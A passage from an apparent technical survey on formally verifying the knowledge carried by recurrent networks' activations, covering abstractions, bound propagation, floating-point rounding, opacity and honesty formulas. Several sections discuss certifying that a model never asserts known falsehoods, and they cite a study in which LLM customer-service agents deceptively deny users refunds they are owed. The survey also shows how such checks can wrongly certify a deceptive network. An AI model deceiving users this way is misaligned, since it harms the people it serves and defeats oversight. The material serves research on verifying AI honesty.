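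One can avoid the problem by verifying the extracted machine and then using it in place of the network. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, extract a policy from a recurrent network and check it against a model of the environment in which the agent sees only part of the state and actions have random results. They then use the result to improve either the extracted policy or the network. The guarantee covers the extracted policy, so it is fully useful only to someone willing to deploy that policy.

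### Bounds on every successor

The alternative is to calculate with sets of hidden states. Bound propagation starts with a lower and an upper bound on each number and passes these bounds through each of the network's operations in turn. The resulting intervals contain every value the numbers could take, along with some they could not.

Applying this to a cell S and an input gives a set that is guaranteed to contain every possible next hidden state. If the abstract model has a step from S to every cell that overlaps this set, it has all the may transitions, so it meets the condition on steps without any sampling.

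Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, use bound propagation to verify several recurrent agents acting in a shared environment. They start with a single set containing the initial states of the environment and the agents, and propagate it one time step at a time, rather than building a model with many cells. If the final bounds satisfy the specification, so does the system. Otherwise the method returns "Unknown", because the violation may come from a spurious state.

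Their example shows how loose the bounds can become. A network receives two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 at each step, and updates a number z, which starts at 0, as follows:

y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
y₂ = x₁ + x₂
z′ = max(0, y₁ − y₂ + z)

Bound propagation gives y₁ ≤ 1 and y₂ ≥ 0, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step and reaches 3 after three steps. But z stays at 0, because y₁ is never greater than y₂. The bound is too high because bound propagation treats y₁ and y₂ as independent, although both depend on the same inputs. In the one-number network, the spurious step started from a particular hidden state in the cell. Here, no state in the set has a step to z = 3, and the error comes from the arithmetic of the bounds.

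When bound propagation is inconclusive, Hosseini and colleagues switch to an exact method. They write the network's operations as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with both continuous and whole-number variables. Each ReLU, the function max(0, y), needs a yes-or-no variable to record whether y is positive. Bound propagation can often show that y always has the same sign, which makes this variable unnecessary.

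They tested this on a simulated lunar lander controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units each, checking whether the lander's angle is below a given limit after t steps. For ten steps, the combined method took 396 to 553 seconds, while the mixed-integer program alone took 1,392 to 2,241 seconds. The earlier method of Akintunde, Kevorchian, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2019), which unrolls the recurrent network into a large network with a copy for every time step, took over two hours for five steps and exceeded the 10,000-second limit for six. Bound propagation alone settled only 7 of the 30 questions, all about the first three steps.

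Claims about all future steps are undecidable in general for these systems, but an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every initial state and that no step leaves, can sometimes prove them. In the terms used here, it is an abstraction with a single reachable cell, whose only may transition leads back to itself. Hosseini and colleagues used such sets to prove that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units balances a pole on a cart forever. The checks took 5 to 12 seconds. For a network with one layer of 32 units, two of the four checks timed out.

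Their specification language has no knowledge operator, and its atoms describe only the environment. They note that adding atoms about the hidden state would be trivial. Adding a knowledge operator would take more work because it compares different runs that end in the same hidden state.

### Must transitions need another proof

An enclosure limits where hidden states can go, but it does not show that every state in a cell goes to a particular cell unless the enclosure lies inside a single cell. In that case, the may transition is also a must transition, as in the test that MCMAS-PA applies to actions. All six transitions in the three-cell model of the one-number network are both may and must transitions for this reason.

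If the enclosure touches several cells, each must transition from a cell S to a cell T needs its own proof. One way to prove it is to compute the backward set of T, which contains every hidden state from which some input leads into T. The must transition exists exactly when this set contains all of S. In the two-cell model, the backward set of the upper cell for input 0 is {1}, so the troublesome step is not a must transition for that input, and separating {1} from the rest of its cell removes the step. An over-approximation of the backward set cannot be used for this proof, because it may include states that have no step into T.

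In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks via Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu (2026) compute exact forward and backward reachable sets for ReLU networks. They call a ReLU unstable if its input can have either sign. Each unstable ReLU adds a binary variable to the description of the set, so N of them can divide the set into up to 2^N pieces.

To limit this growth, the user can choose how many unstable ReLUs to treat exactly. The method replaces the graph of each remaining one with a triangle that encloses it. If the input ranges from −a to b, the triangle has area ab/2. The ReLUs with the largest triangles stay exact because replacing them would add the most error. Treating more ReLUs exactly can shrink the computed set but never enlarge it.

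Zhang and Xu tested the method on two carts joined by springs. A network with 4 hidden units models the carts, and another with 8 controls them. Over five time steps, the number of unstable ReLUs rises to 9, few enough to compute the exact sets. But the sets describe the positions and velocities of the carts, and the hidden states always start at zero. Getting must transitions between cells of hidden states would require starting the computation from every hidden state in a cell. Zhang and Xu say that other starting values are an easy extension but do not try them.

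### When rounding makes a spurious point real

Hosseini et al. and Zhang and Xu define their networks over the real numbers, as does the proof that the one-number network always knows its last input. But computers round numbers, and rounding to the 24 significant binary digits of the usual 32-bit format is enough to change the verdict.

Suppose the one-number network receives a long series of ones. After 24 of them, h is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, the largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1. In exact arithmetic, another input of 1 would give 1 − 2⁻²⁵, which lies halfway between that number and 1. The standard rule rounds a tie to the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0, so after 25 ones h is exactly 1. If the next input is 0, h becomes ½.

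Now start again with 25 zeros followed by a single 1. The hidden state is 0 until the last step, when it too becomes ½. The two runs have the same length and end in the same hidden state, but the last input was 0 in one and 1 in the other. At h = ½, the network does not know its last input. (At every other value it does.)

The point that the two-cell model added is therefore spurious in the idealised network but real in the 32-bit network, where splitting cells further cannot remove it. The test that compares two runs would find this pair and correctly report a real counterexample.

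Either route can lead to this error. Only one of the roughly 67 million sequences of 26 inputs ends in 0 with h at ½ or above, and no shorter sequence does. An automaton extracted from sampled runs would almost certainly miss that sequence and still agree with the network on practically every test. Bound propagation over the real numbers would miss it too, because its proof would be valid for the network computed over the real numbers, not for the network as it actually runs.

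Bounds can allow for rounding if the calculation always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. The largest 32-bit number in [½, 1) is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, and on input 1 the upper bound for the next state rounds up to 1. The model then has a may transition to {1}, and from there input 0 leads back to ½ in the second cell, so the model is no longer enough to prove that the network always knows its last input. Whether the network does know it depends on how the machine rounds. If the machine always rounded towards zero, h would stay at 1 − 2⁻²⁴ however many ones arrived, and the network would know its last input.

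The environment can be idealised as well. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the trigonometric functions in the simulated worlds they used with piecewise-linear approximations. A proof about the approximation holds for the simulator only if the approximation encloses the original or has an error bound that the proof takes into account.

### The sizes reached so far

Rounding makes the state space finite but still very large. There are about a billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 1, so 32 hidden units with values in this range have around 10^289 possible combinations. Splitting each unit's range in two reduces this to 2^32, or about four billion cells, and each additional unit doubles the number.

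Most of these combinations never occur, and including them can overstate how often a network acts unsafely. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to cross a grid without hitting obstacles and measured how often a hidden state would lead to a collision. In a 4 × 4 grid, a network with only 4 hidden units chose unsafe actions for 23.87% of hidden states drawn at random from the whole range, but for only 1.44% of those it could have in the given situation.

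A method based on linear bounds took 223 seconds to compute the second figure. It took 1,051 seconds for an 8 × 8 grid and 8 hidden units, and with 12 units it did not finish within 45 minutes. Marzari and Marchesini therefore propose a statistical method. They record the hidden states that occur during training and train a classifier to recognise plausible ones. They then sample up to a million candidates at random and test those the classifier accepts. This takes a few hundredths of a second and handles 32 hidden units for each of two agents that push a box together.

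The result is an estimate with an error margin of a few percentage points at 99% confidence. That may be what an engineer wants to know about collisions, but it cannot replace a may-transition model. The classifier may reject a real hidden state that was absent from training, and here it certainly accepts some unreachable ones. With finitely many observations and actions, each history produces a single hidden state, so the reachable states are isolated values that a random draw would almost never hit. Yet the classifier accepted about 13% of the candidates in the smallest grid, so it must accept whole regions around the recorded states.

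More samples cannot make up for this either when the exception is rare. Marzari and Marchesini point out that the number of samples the guarantee requires grows with the square of the precision. The exceptional sequence in the rounding example has a frequency of one in 67 million, and estimating a rate to within that margin would take more than 10^16 samples.

| Method | Largest hidden state | Steps covered | Basis of the result |
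|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | GRU network of hidden size 500 | no fixed limit | sampled runs |
| Marzari and Marchesini | 32 units for each of two agents | one decision | random samples and a learned classifier |
| Linear bounds, as tested by Marzari and Marchesini | 8 units | one decision | calculation, with a learned classifier |
| Hosseini and colleagues | two layers of 32 units | 10 | proof over the real numbers |
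| Zhang and Xu | 4 and 8 units | 5 | exact sets over the real numbers |

With several agents, the guaranteed methods can handle only smaller networks. Hosseini and colleagues verified systems of up to four agents, whose networks had two layers of 8 units each, over up to nine steps. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

### Language models and belief states

Language models are far larger than any of these networks. Most are transformers, which are not recurrent. A transformer computes each new token from stored activations for all the earlier ones, so its internal state grows with the text. To define knowledge in terms of a transformer's local state, a researcher first has to choose which activations belong to that state.

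Research on the internal states of these models often starts with text from a known source. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses hidden Markov models as simple models of natural text. Such a source has a finite set of hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a hidden state, and a matrix T^(x) gives the joint probability of emitting token x and making each possible move. An observer who knows the matrices but sees only the tokens can work out a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If η is the row vector of initial probabilities, the belief after the tokens x₁, …, x_t is the vector

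η T^(x₁) ⋯ T^(x_t),

divided by the sum of its entries. In all but one of the sources in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, the hidden dynamics are richer than the probabilities of the next token, so predicting one token at a time does not require everything that the belief state contains.

A finite source can produce infinitely many belief states. Suppose the source picks one of two coins at the start and tosses it forever. The first coin lands heads with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. After k more heads than tails, the odds are 2^k to 1 in favour of the first coin. Each k gives a different belief, so a model that tracked the belief exactly would need infinitely many internal states, and a finite abstraction would have to merge some of them.

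Belief also differs from knowledge. After ten more heads than tails, the observer is 99.9% sure that the coin is the first one but does not know it, because the second coin can produce the same tosses. The observer's knowledge depends only on which hidden states still have a probability above zero. A source with m hidden states allows at most 2^m − 1 sets of still-possible states, so an ideal observer's knowledge always has a finite model, even when its beliefs do not. Showing that a language model's activations match these beliefs on many sampled texts would not prove the condition on steps, which also covers unsampled texts.

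## Which claims about a network's knowledge an abstraction can certify

A finite model that has all the may transitions of a recurrent network can prove only some claims about what the network knows. Which ones it can prove depends on the formula and on whether the claim concerns the network's exact activations or only the cell that contains them.

### Two ways to read a cell

Take the network from the previous section whose hidden state is a single number h, with h′ = h/2 + x/2 for each input x, and assume exact arithmetic for now. Consider two points:

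| Inputs so far | h | Cell | Last input but one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | ½ | [½, 1) | 0 |
| 1, 1 | ¾ | [½, 1) | 1 |

At the second point, the network knows that its second-to-last input was 1. The binary digits of h are the inputs in reverse order, so h can be ¾ only if the last two inputs were 1. The three-cell model cannot prove this, because the cell [½, 1) contains both points.

If we use cells only for proofs, the claim is about h itself. "Knows" then carries over from the cell, because a plain fact that is true at every reachable point of the model in that cell is also true at every real point with the same h. "Does not know" does not carry over, because a proof of ignorance needs a real point with exactly the same h. The two points above disagree about the second-to-last input, but their values of h also differ, so neither shows that the network is ignorant at the other.

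We can instead treat the cell as the local state. Suppose a light is on whenever h ≥ ½, and an operator sees only the light. Actual runs reach both points, and the light is on at both, so the operator does not know the second-to-last input. The two runs are enough to prove this. But the conclusion is about the operator, and the network's activations still carry the information that the light leaves out.

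This second reading is right for any part of a system that receives only the cell, such as a controller that gets a category instead of the numbers behind it, but wrong for a network whose later layers receive h in full. The network knows every plain fact that the operator knows, because h determines whether the light is on.

### Five claims

An engineer might want to certify the five claims below about a network's exact activations. K is the network's knowledge operator, p is a fact about the environment, and s means that a secret bit is 1. The atom "says p" is true when the network's output counts as an assertion of p.

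| Claim | Formula | In ACTLK? | What a proof needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present state carries p | K p | yes | an over-approximation |
| The state always carries whether p | AG(K p ∨ K ¬p) | yes | an over-approximation |
| The network never learns the secret | AG(¬K s ∧ ¬K ¬s) | no | for every reachable point, a real point with the same activations and the other value of the bit |
| It asserts only what it knows | AG(says p → K p) | yes | an over-approximation |
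| It never asserts what it knows to be false | AG(says p → ¬K ¬p) | no | for every reachable assertion of p, a real point with the same activations where p is true |

The state always carries whether p is true exactly when some function of the activations, however complicated, gives the truth value of p on every run. A finite model proves that such a function exists if p has the same value at all the reachable points in each cell. Researchers often look for one by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. A probe that is right on every test sample is evidence that the function exists, but an untested run could still end in the same activations as a tested run with the opposite value of p.

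### Asserting only what it knows

The formula AG(says p → K p) means that at every point, the network either does not assert p or knows p. The only negation applies to an atom, so an over-approximation can prove the formula. Suppose the output layer of the one-number network reports "the last input was 1" whenever h ≥ ½. In the three-cell model, the last input is 1 at every reachable point in [½, 1), so whenever the network makes this report, it knows the report is true.

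The formula AG(says p → K p), "the network asserts p only when it knows p", is usually equivalent to AG(says p → p), "every assertion of p is true", which a checker without a knowledge operator can verify. A network's output usually depends only on its activations, so the network makes the same assertion at every point with the same activations. If all its assertions of p are true, p is therefore true at all those points, and the network knows p. The same holds if the system draws its output at random, provided the draw is independent of the environment.

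### Never asserting a known falsehood

*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) presents a logic of lying that sorts announcements by what the speaker believes and leaves out the intention to deceive. Someone who announces p is truthful if she believes p, lies if she believes ¬p, and bluffs if she believes neither. If we replace belief with knowledge, the formula AG(says p → K p) excludes both lies and bluffs, while AG(says p → ¬K ¬p) excludes only lies.

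The replacement also changes how honest mistakes are classified. In van Ditmarsch's logic, a truthful announcement can be false, because the speaker only has to believe it. If the speaker must know it instead, a false announcement cannot be truthful, so a mistaken assertion is either a bluff or a lie.

The one-number network makes such a mistake in 32-bit arithmetic. After 25 ones and a zero, rounding leaves h at exactly ½, so the network wrongly reports that its last input was 1. But h is also ½ after a single input of 1, when the report is true, so at h = ½ the network does not know whether its report is true. At every other reachable h ≥ ½ the report is true. The network therefore never reports something it knows to be false, and the fifth claim holds of it although the fourth does not.

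An over-approximation can wrongly certify the fifth claim. Suppose we reverse the output layer, so that it reports "the last input was 0" whenever h ≥ ½. In exact arithmetic, every such report is false, and the network knows it. But the two-cell model, with cells [0, ½) and [½, 1], has a spurious point in the upper cell where the last input was 0. The network therefore seems not to know that the report is false, and the fifth formula is true of the model, even though the actual network asserts a known falsehood every time it receives a 1.

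One safe shortcut is to prove AG(says p → p) on an over-approximation. Then p is true wherever the network asserts it, so the network cannot know there that p is false. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn's 2015 rule, which counts only the present point as a witness, gives the same result. This works only for networks that are never wrong when they assert p. If a network sometimes asserts p when p is false, without knowing that it is false, the proof needs a separate witness for each state where this happens.

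Proving that a network does assert a known falsehood is easier. It requires one real run to a point where the network asserts p, and an over-approximation that proves K ¬p there. For the reversed output layer, input 1 gives such a run, and the three-cell model proves K ¬p at that point.

Empirical tests of language models also look for statements a model knows to be false, but they define knowledge differently. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) places customer-service agents in 112 cases where the company would prefer to deny a user something they are owed. The test first uses a neutral question to confirm that the agent knows about the entitlement, then adds the incentive to deny it. Across eighteen models, the amount of deception varied substantially between model families.

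A correct answer to a neutral question neither implies K p nor follows from it. Suppose p is the claim that the user is owed something. If the agent guesses correctly in a state that also occurs when the user is owed nothing, K p is false. If its activations encode the entitlement on every run, K p is true even when its answer is wrong. Testing with neutral questions can find deception in the cases it covers, but a proof would have to cover every run.

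### Never learning a secret

Security researchers call the third claim opacity. Bollig (2026) writes it as G ¬K P φ in his lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, where G means "always" on every run and P means "at some time in the past". The formula means that the observer never knows that the secret event φ has happened. It allows the observer to know that φ has not happened, which is why the table above needs two parts to protect both values of a bit.

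Bollig compares this with diagnosis, where an observer should learn of every fault. This requirement is G(φ → F K P φ), where F means "eventually". If φ is an atom, the only negation in the formula is the one the implication applies to φ. An over-approximation that preserves the observations is therefore enough to prove that a monitor will detect every fault, but not that a spy never learns a secret.

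If the spy watches the network's outputs from outside and records them all, the spy's knowledge calls for perfect recall instead of the observational reading. This makes checking much harder, even without abstraction. Bollig (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, proves that model checking is EXPSPACE-complete for a logic that covers such formulas, so the memory needed grows exponentially in the worst case. The problem is this hard even with one agent and one knowledge operator.

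An abstraction can support a proof of secrecy if it satisfies a stronger condition than simulation. Liu, Yin and colleagues (*On Approximate Opacity of Stochastic Control Systems*, 2024) define a relation between a system and its finite abstraction that measures how much the two differ in opacity. They use it to verify on the abstraction how likely the original system is to satisfy opacity.

For secrets, the external notion of knowledge is the right one, because anyone who can read the activations could work out the secret whether or not the network uses it. Opacity research makes the same assumption about the attacker. In *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (2026), the intruder knows the full system model, and a system counts as opaque only if the intruder can never be certain that it is in a secret state. The third claim also rules out only certainty,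 so it still holds if a spy is 99.9% sure of the bit.

### Assumptions outside the theorem

The preservation theorem relates one mathematical model to another. Its result applies to the network in use only under several assumptions that the theorem cannot prove.

If the model of the environment leaves out possible inputs, it also leaves out points, so the network has fewer possibilities to rule out and seems to know more than it does. For example, if we assume that the 32-bit network never receives more than 23 ones in a row, then h never reaches 1 and the network always knows its last input. (From h = 0 it takes 25 ones to round h up to 1, but after the inputs 1, 1, 0 it takes only 24.) The proof is correct for the restricted environment, but it no longer applies once a 24th consecutive 1 arrives. In the extreme case, if the model contains only one unchanging situation, any network knows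 everything about that situation, even a network that ignores its input.

Extra inputs have the opposite effect. They can only make proofs of the first, second and fourth claims fail, but they can supply false witnesses for the third and fifth. Bollig warns in lecture notes that a model that abstracts from details may include executions that are impossible in reality. To prove claims of knowledge, we therefore need a model that includes every input that can occur, while witnesses for ignorance must come from inputs that we are sure can occur.

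An engineer can also check some assumptions while the system runs. For example, a counter could raise an alarm at the 24th consecutive 1, when the proof about the restricted environment stops applying.

Facts that a network learned during training are harder to fit into the model. Let p be "Paris is the capital of France". If p is true on every run, every network knows it, trained or not. If we add runs where the capital is Lyon but keep the same weights, no network knows p unless its input reveals it. To describe learning, the model would need runs that begin before training and differ in their training data and the resulting weights.

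*Telling FIBS* (2026), which studies probes that detect false statements by language models, sets practical criteria instead. It defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false, and acknowledges that it is hard in general to say what a model believes. One criterion is that the model predicts a training corpus well and could not do so without having internalised the fact.

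The atoms need a formal meaning too. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) defines a network's beliefs by mapping its states to interpretations of a logical language and combining these interpretations, so the beliefs depend on the chosen mapping. K does not need such a mapping for p, because p describes the environment. But "says p" needs a rule for which outputs count as assertions of p. This rule is simple for a classifier with fixed labels, but for free text it has to cover paraphrases, quotations, irony and hints.

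Some errors in these definitions are harmless. If the rule for "says p" counts too many outputs as assertions, the fourth and fifth formulas become harder to prove, but a proof still covers all the real assertions. Replacing p in these formulas with a condition that implies it is also safe. But if the rule misses some assertions, or p is replaced with a weaker condition, a network can be certified even though it does not meet the claim.

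The proof also has to use the same arithmetic as the deployed network, because rounding alone makes the fourth claim false for the one-number network.

### Perception networks and the best case

Text alone may not show what a model knows, which is a reason to check its activations. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) argues that an observer who sees only text cannot verify whether a model is honest about its knowledge, whatever the model's size or training, though the formal results depend on the paper's own definitions. It proposes that models also export internal signals that they cannot control independently. A proof about activations would at least not rely on a network's reports about itself, and it would cover rare inputs that tests are likely to miss.

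Such proofs are most feasible when engineers design the agent's local state and a network supplies only part of it. In neuro-symbolic agents, a neural network perceives the environment and a conventional program chooses the actions. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) describes a vehicle approaching a pedestrian crossing. A network takes two successive positions of the pedestrian and returns one of three percepts: "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely" to cross. The vehicle's state consists of its speed and the current percept, which is its only access to the environment.

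The network has ReLU units, so it divides the continuous space of positions into finitely many polyhedra, each with one percept. Yan and colleagues compute the polyhedra by working backwards from the percepts. Two situations are indistinguishable to the vehicle exactly when its speed and percept are the same in both. The percept is the local state by design, so the two readings of a cell give the same answer.

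This division would let a checker test what the vehicle knows. Let x₁ and x₂ be the pedestrian's two horizontal positions, where x₂ ≥ x₁ means that the pedestrian is standing still or moving away from the road. When the percept is "very likely", the vehicle knows that the pedestrian is approaching the road if no polyhedron with that percept contains a reachable situation where x₂ ≥ x₁. To prove that the vehicle knows this, the checker could safely treat every position as reachable, but to prove that it does not, the checker would need a counterexample that can occur at the vehicle's present speed.

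Yan and colleagues observe that the network generally classifies a pedestrian with x₂ ≥ x₁ as "unlikely" to cross. When the percept is "very likely to cross", the vehicle knows that x₂ < x₁ only if no reachable position in the "very likely" polyhedra has x₂ ≥ x₁. The percept only labels a set of positions, so the vehicle cannot know what the pedestrian intends unless the environment model has a variable for intention.

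Their method approximates the best expected reward that the vehicle can guarantee against a pedestrian who sees everything, and finds strategies for achieving it. The method does not use the polyhedra to check formulas about knowledge. A single-agent version, *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023), updates the agent's local state with each percept and describes this as a way to model how the agent acquires knowledge.

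Other verification work on neural agents, including that of Hosseini and colleagues, has used specifications about time and ability:

- Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, check what agents with perception networks can bring about within a bounded number of steps. They translate the question into a mixed-integer linear program.
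- *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) reduces systems with arbitrarily many such agents to systems with a bounded number. The experiments use a social dilemma game about guarding, and the specifications come from a bounded fragment of CTL.
- Gutierrez (2026), in *Semantic Foundations of Neuro-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems*, gives each agent a network that predicts the truth value of every atom with a stated confidence. He analyses how hard it is to find equilibria between such agents, and argues that the formal foundations for these systems remain limited.

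Knowledge and belief operators appear in a separate group of papers. In *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021), a classifier knows whatever is true of every input that matches the features it is given. If it is given only part of a loan application, it may not know what to decide. This definition is close to the one used here, but it concerns the visible part of the input, not the activations.

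*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) notes that the links between possible worlds are usually the hard part to write down. For a robot, they depend on which situations its camera can tell apart. The method learns these links as numbers between 0 and 1 and penalizes violations of the chosen axioms. A low penalty does not show that the links match what the camera can distinguish.

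*Continuous Modal Logical Neural Networks* (2026) simulates five rovers that must avoid a chasm. One has a faulty sensor, so it believes the chasm is somewhere else and the real one is safe ground. The researchers represent this rover's belief with a separate simulation that starts from its mistaken estimate, and measure how far it diverges from the simulation that represents knowledge. The experiment shows that the method can detect a false belief once a designer has supplied a model of it, but the method does not extract the belief from a trained network.

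In *Neuro-Symbolic Agents with Modal Logic for Autonomous Diagnostics* (2025), each language-model agent stores its beliefs outside the network, in an explicit Kripke model. A program can inspect the Kripke model directly, but a proof about it does not establish anything about the information in the language model's activations.

These papers do not yet provide a method for certifying what information a trained network's activations carry. The results about networks concern time, ability or reward, while the knowledge and belief operators apply to visible inputs, simulations or explicit models. The fourth claim is closest to current practice because it reduces to a temporal claim when the output depends only on the activations.

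### Carried information is not belief

The most serious objection to calling this "knowledge" is that a network can carry information without using it. Nobody trained the one-number network, yet in exact arithmetic its state determines every input since the first 1. A transformer's stored activations usually determine all the text so far. If they form its local state, the transformer counts as knowing the prime factors of any number in the text, even if it could never compute them.

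This makes the fifth claim much too strict for networks that make ordinary mistakes. Suppose the output layer of the one-number network has a slightly wrong threshold and reports "the last input was 1" whenever h ≥ 0.49. After six ones and a zero, h is about 0.492, so the report is false. No run whose last input is 1 ends in that state, so by the definition the network knows that its report is false. The mistake therefore counts as a lie, even though it comes from an error in one threshold and nothing in the network uses the information that would correct it.

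One response is to restrict the local state to what the output layer can use. With the wrong threshold, the layer distinguishes only h < 0.49 from h ≥ 0.49, and the second set also contains states where the last input was 1, so the false report counts as a bluff. But this restriction can make the fifth claim too easy to satisfy. If the local state is the output alone, a network asserts a known falsehood only if the assertion is false on every run where the network makes it. A network that lies on most occasions would pass if the same assertion were true once. An intermediate layer would avoid both extremes, but the theorem provides no basis for preferring one layer to another.

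### An environment that nobody can list

For a language model, the environment includes everyone who might write to it. We could assume that any text can occur in any state of the world. This covers every possible input, so it is safe for proofs of knowledge, but text then gives no evidence about the world, and the network never knows any fact that can differ between runs. The fourth claim fails as soon as the network asserts such a fact. The fifth claim is true of every network, including one built to deceive, because no network knows that such an assertion is false.

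To avoid this, the modeller has to assume that some inputs are reliable. Suppose a customer-service agent reads in the company's records that a user is owed a refund. If the records are correct on every run in the model, the agent knows about the refund, and a denial counts as a known falsehood. If the records are wrong on even one run that leads to the same activations, the agent does not know about the refund, and the same denial passes the check.
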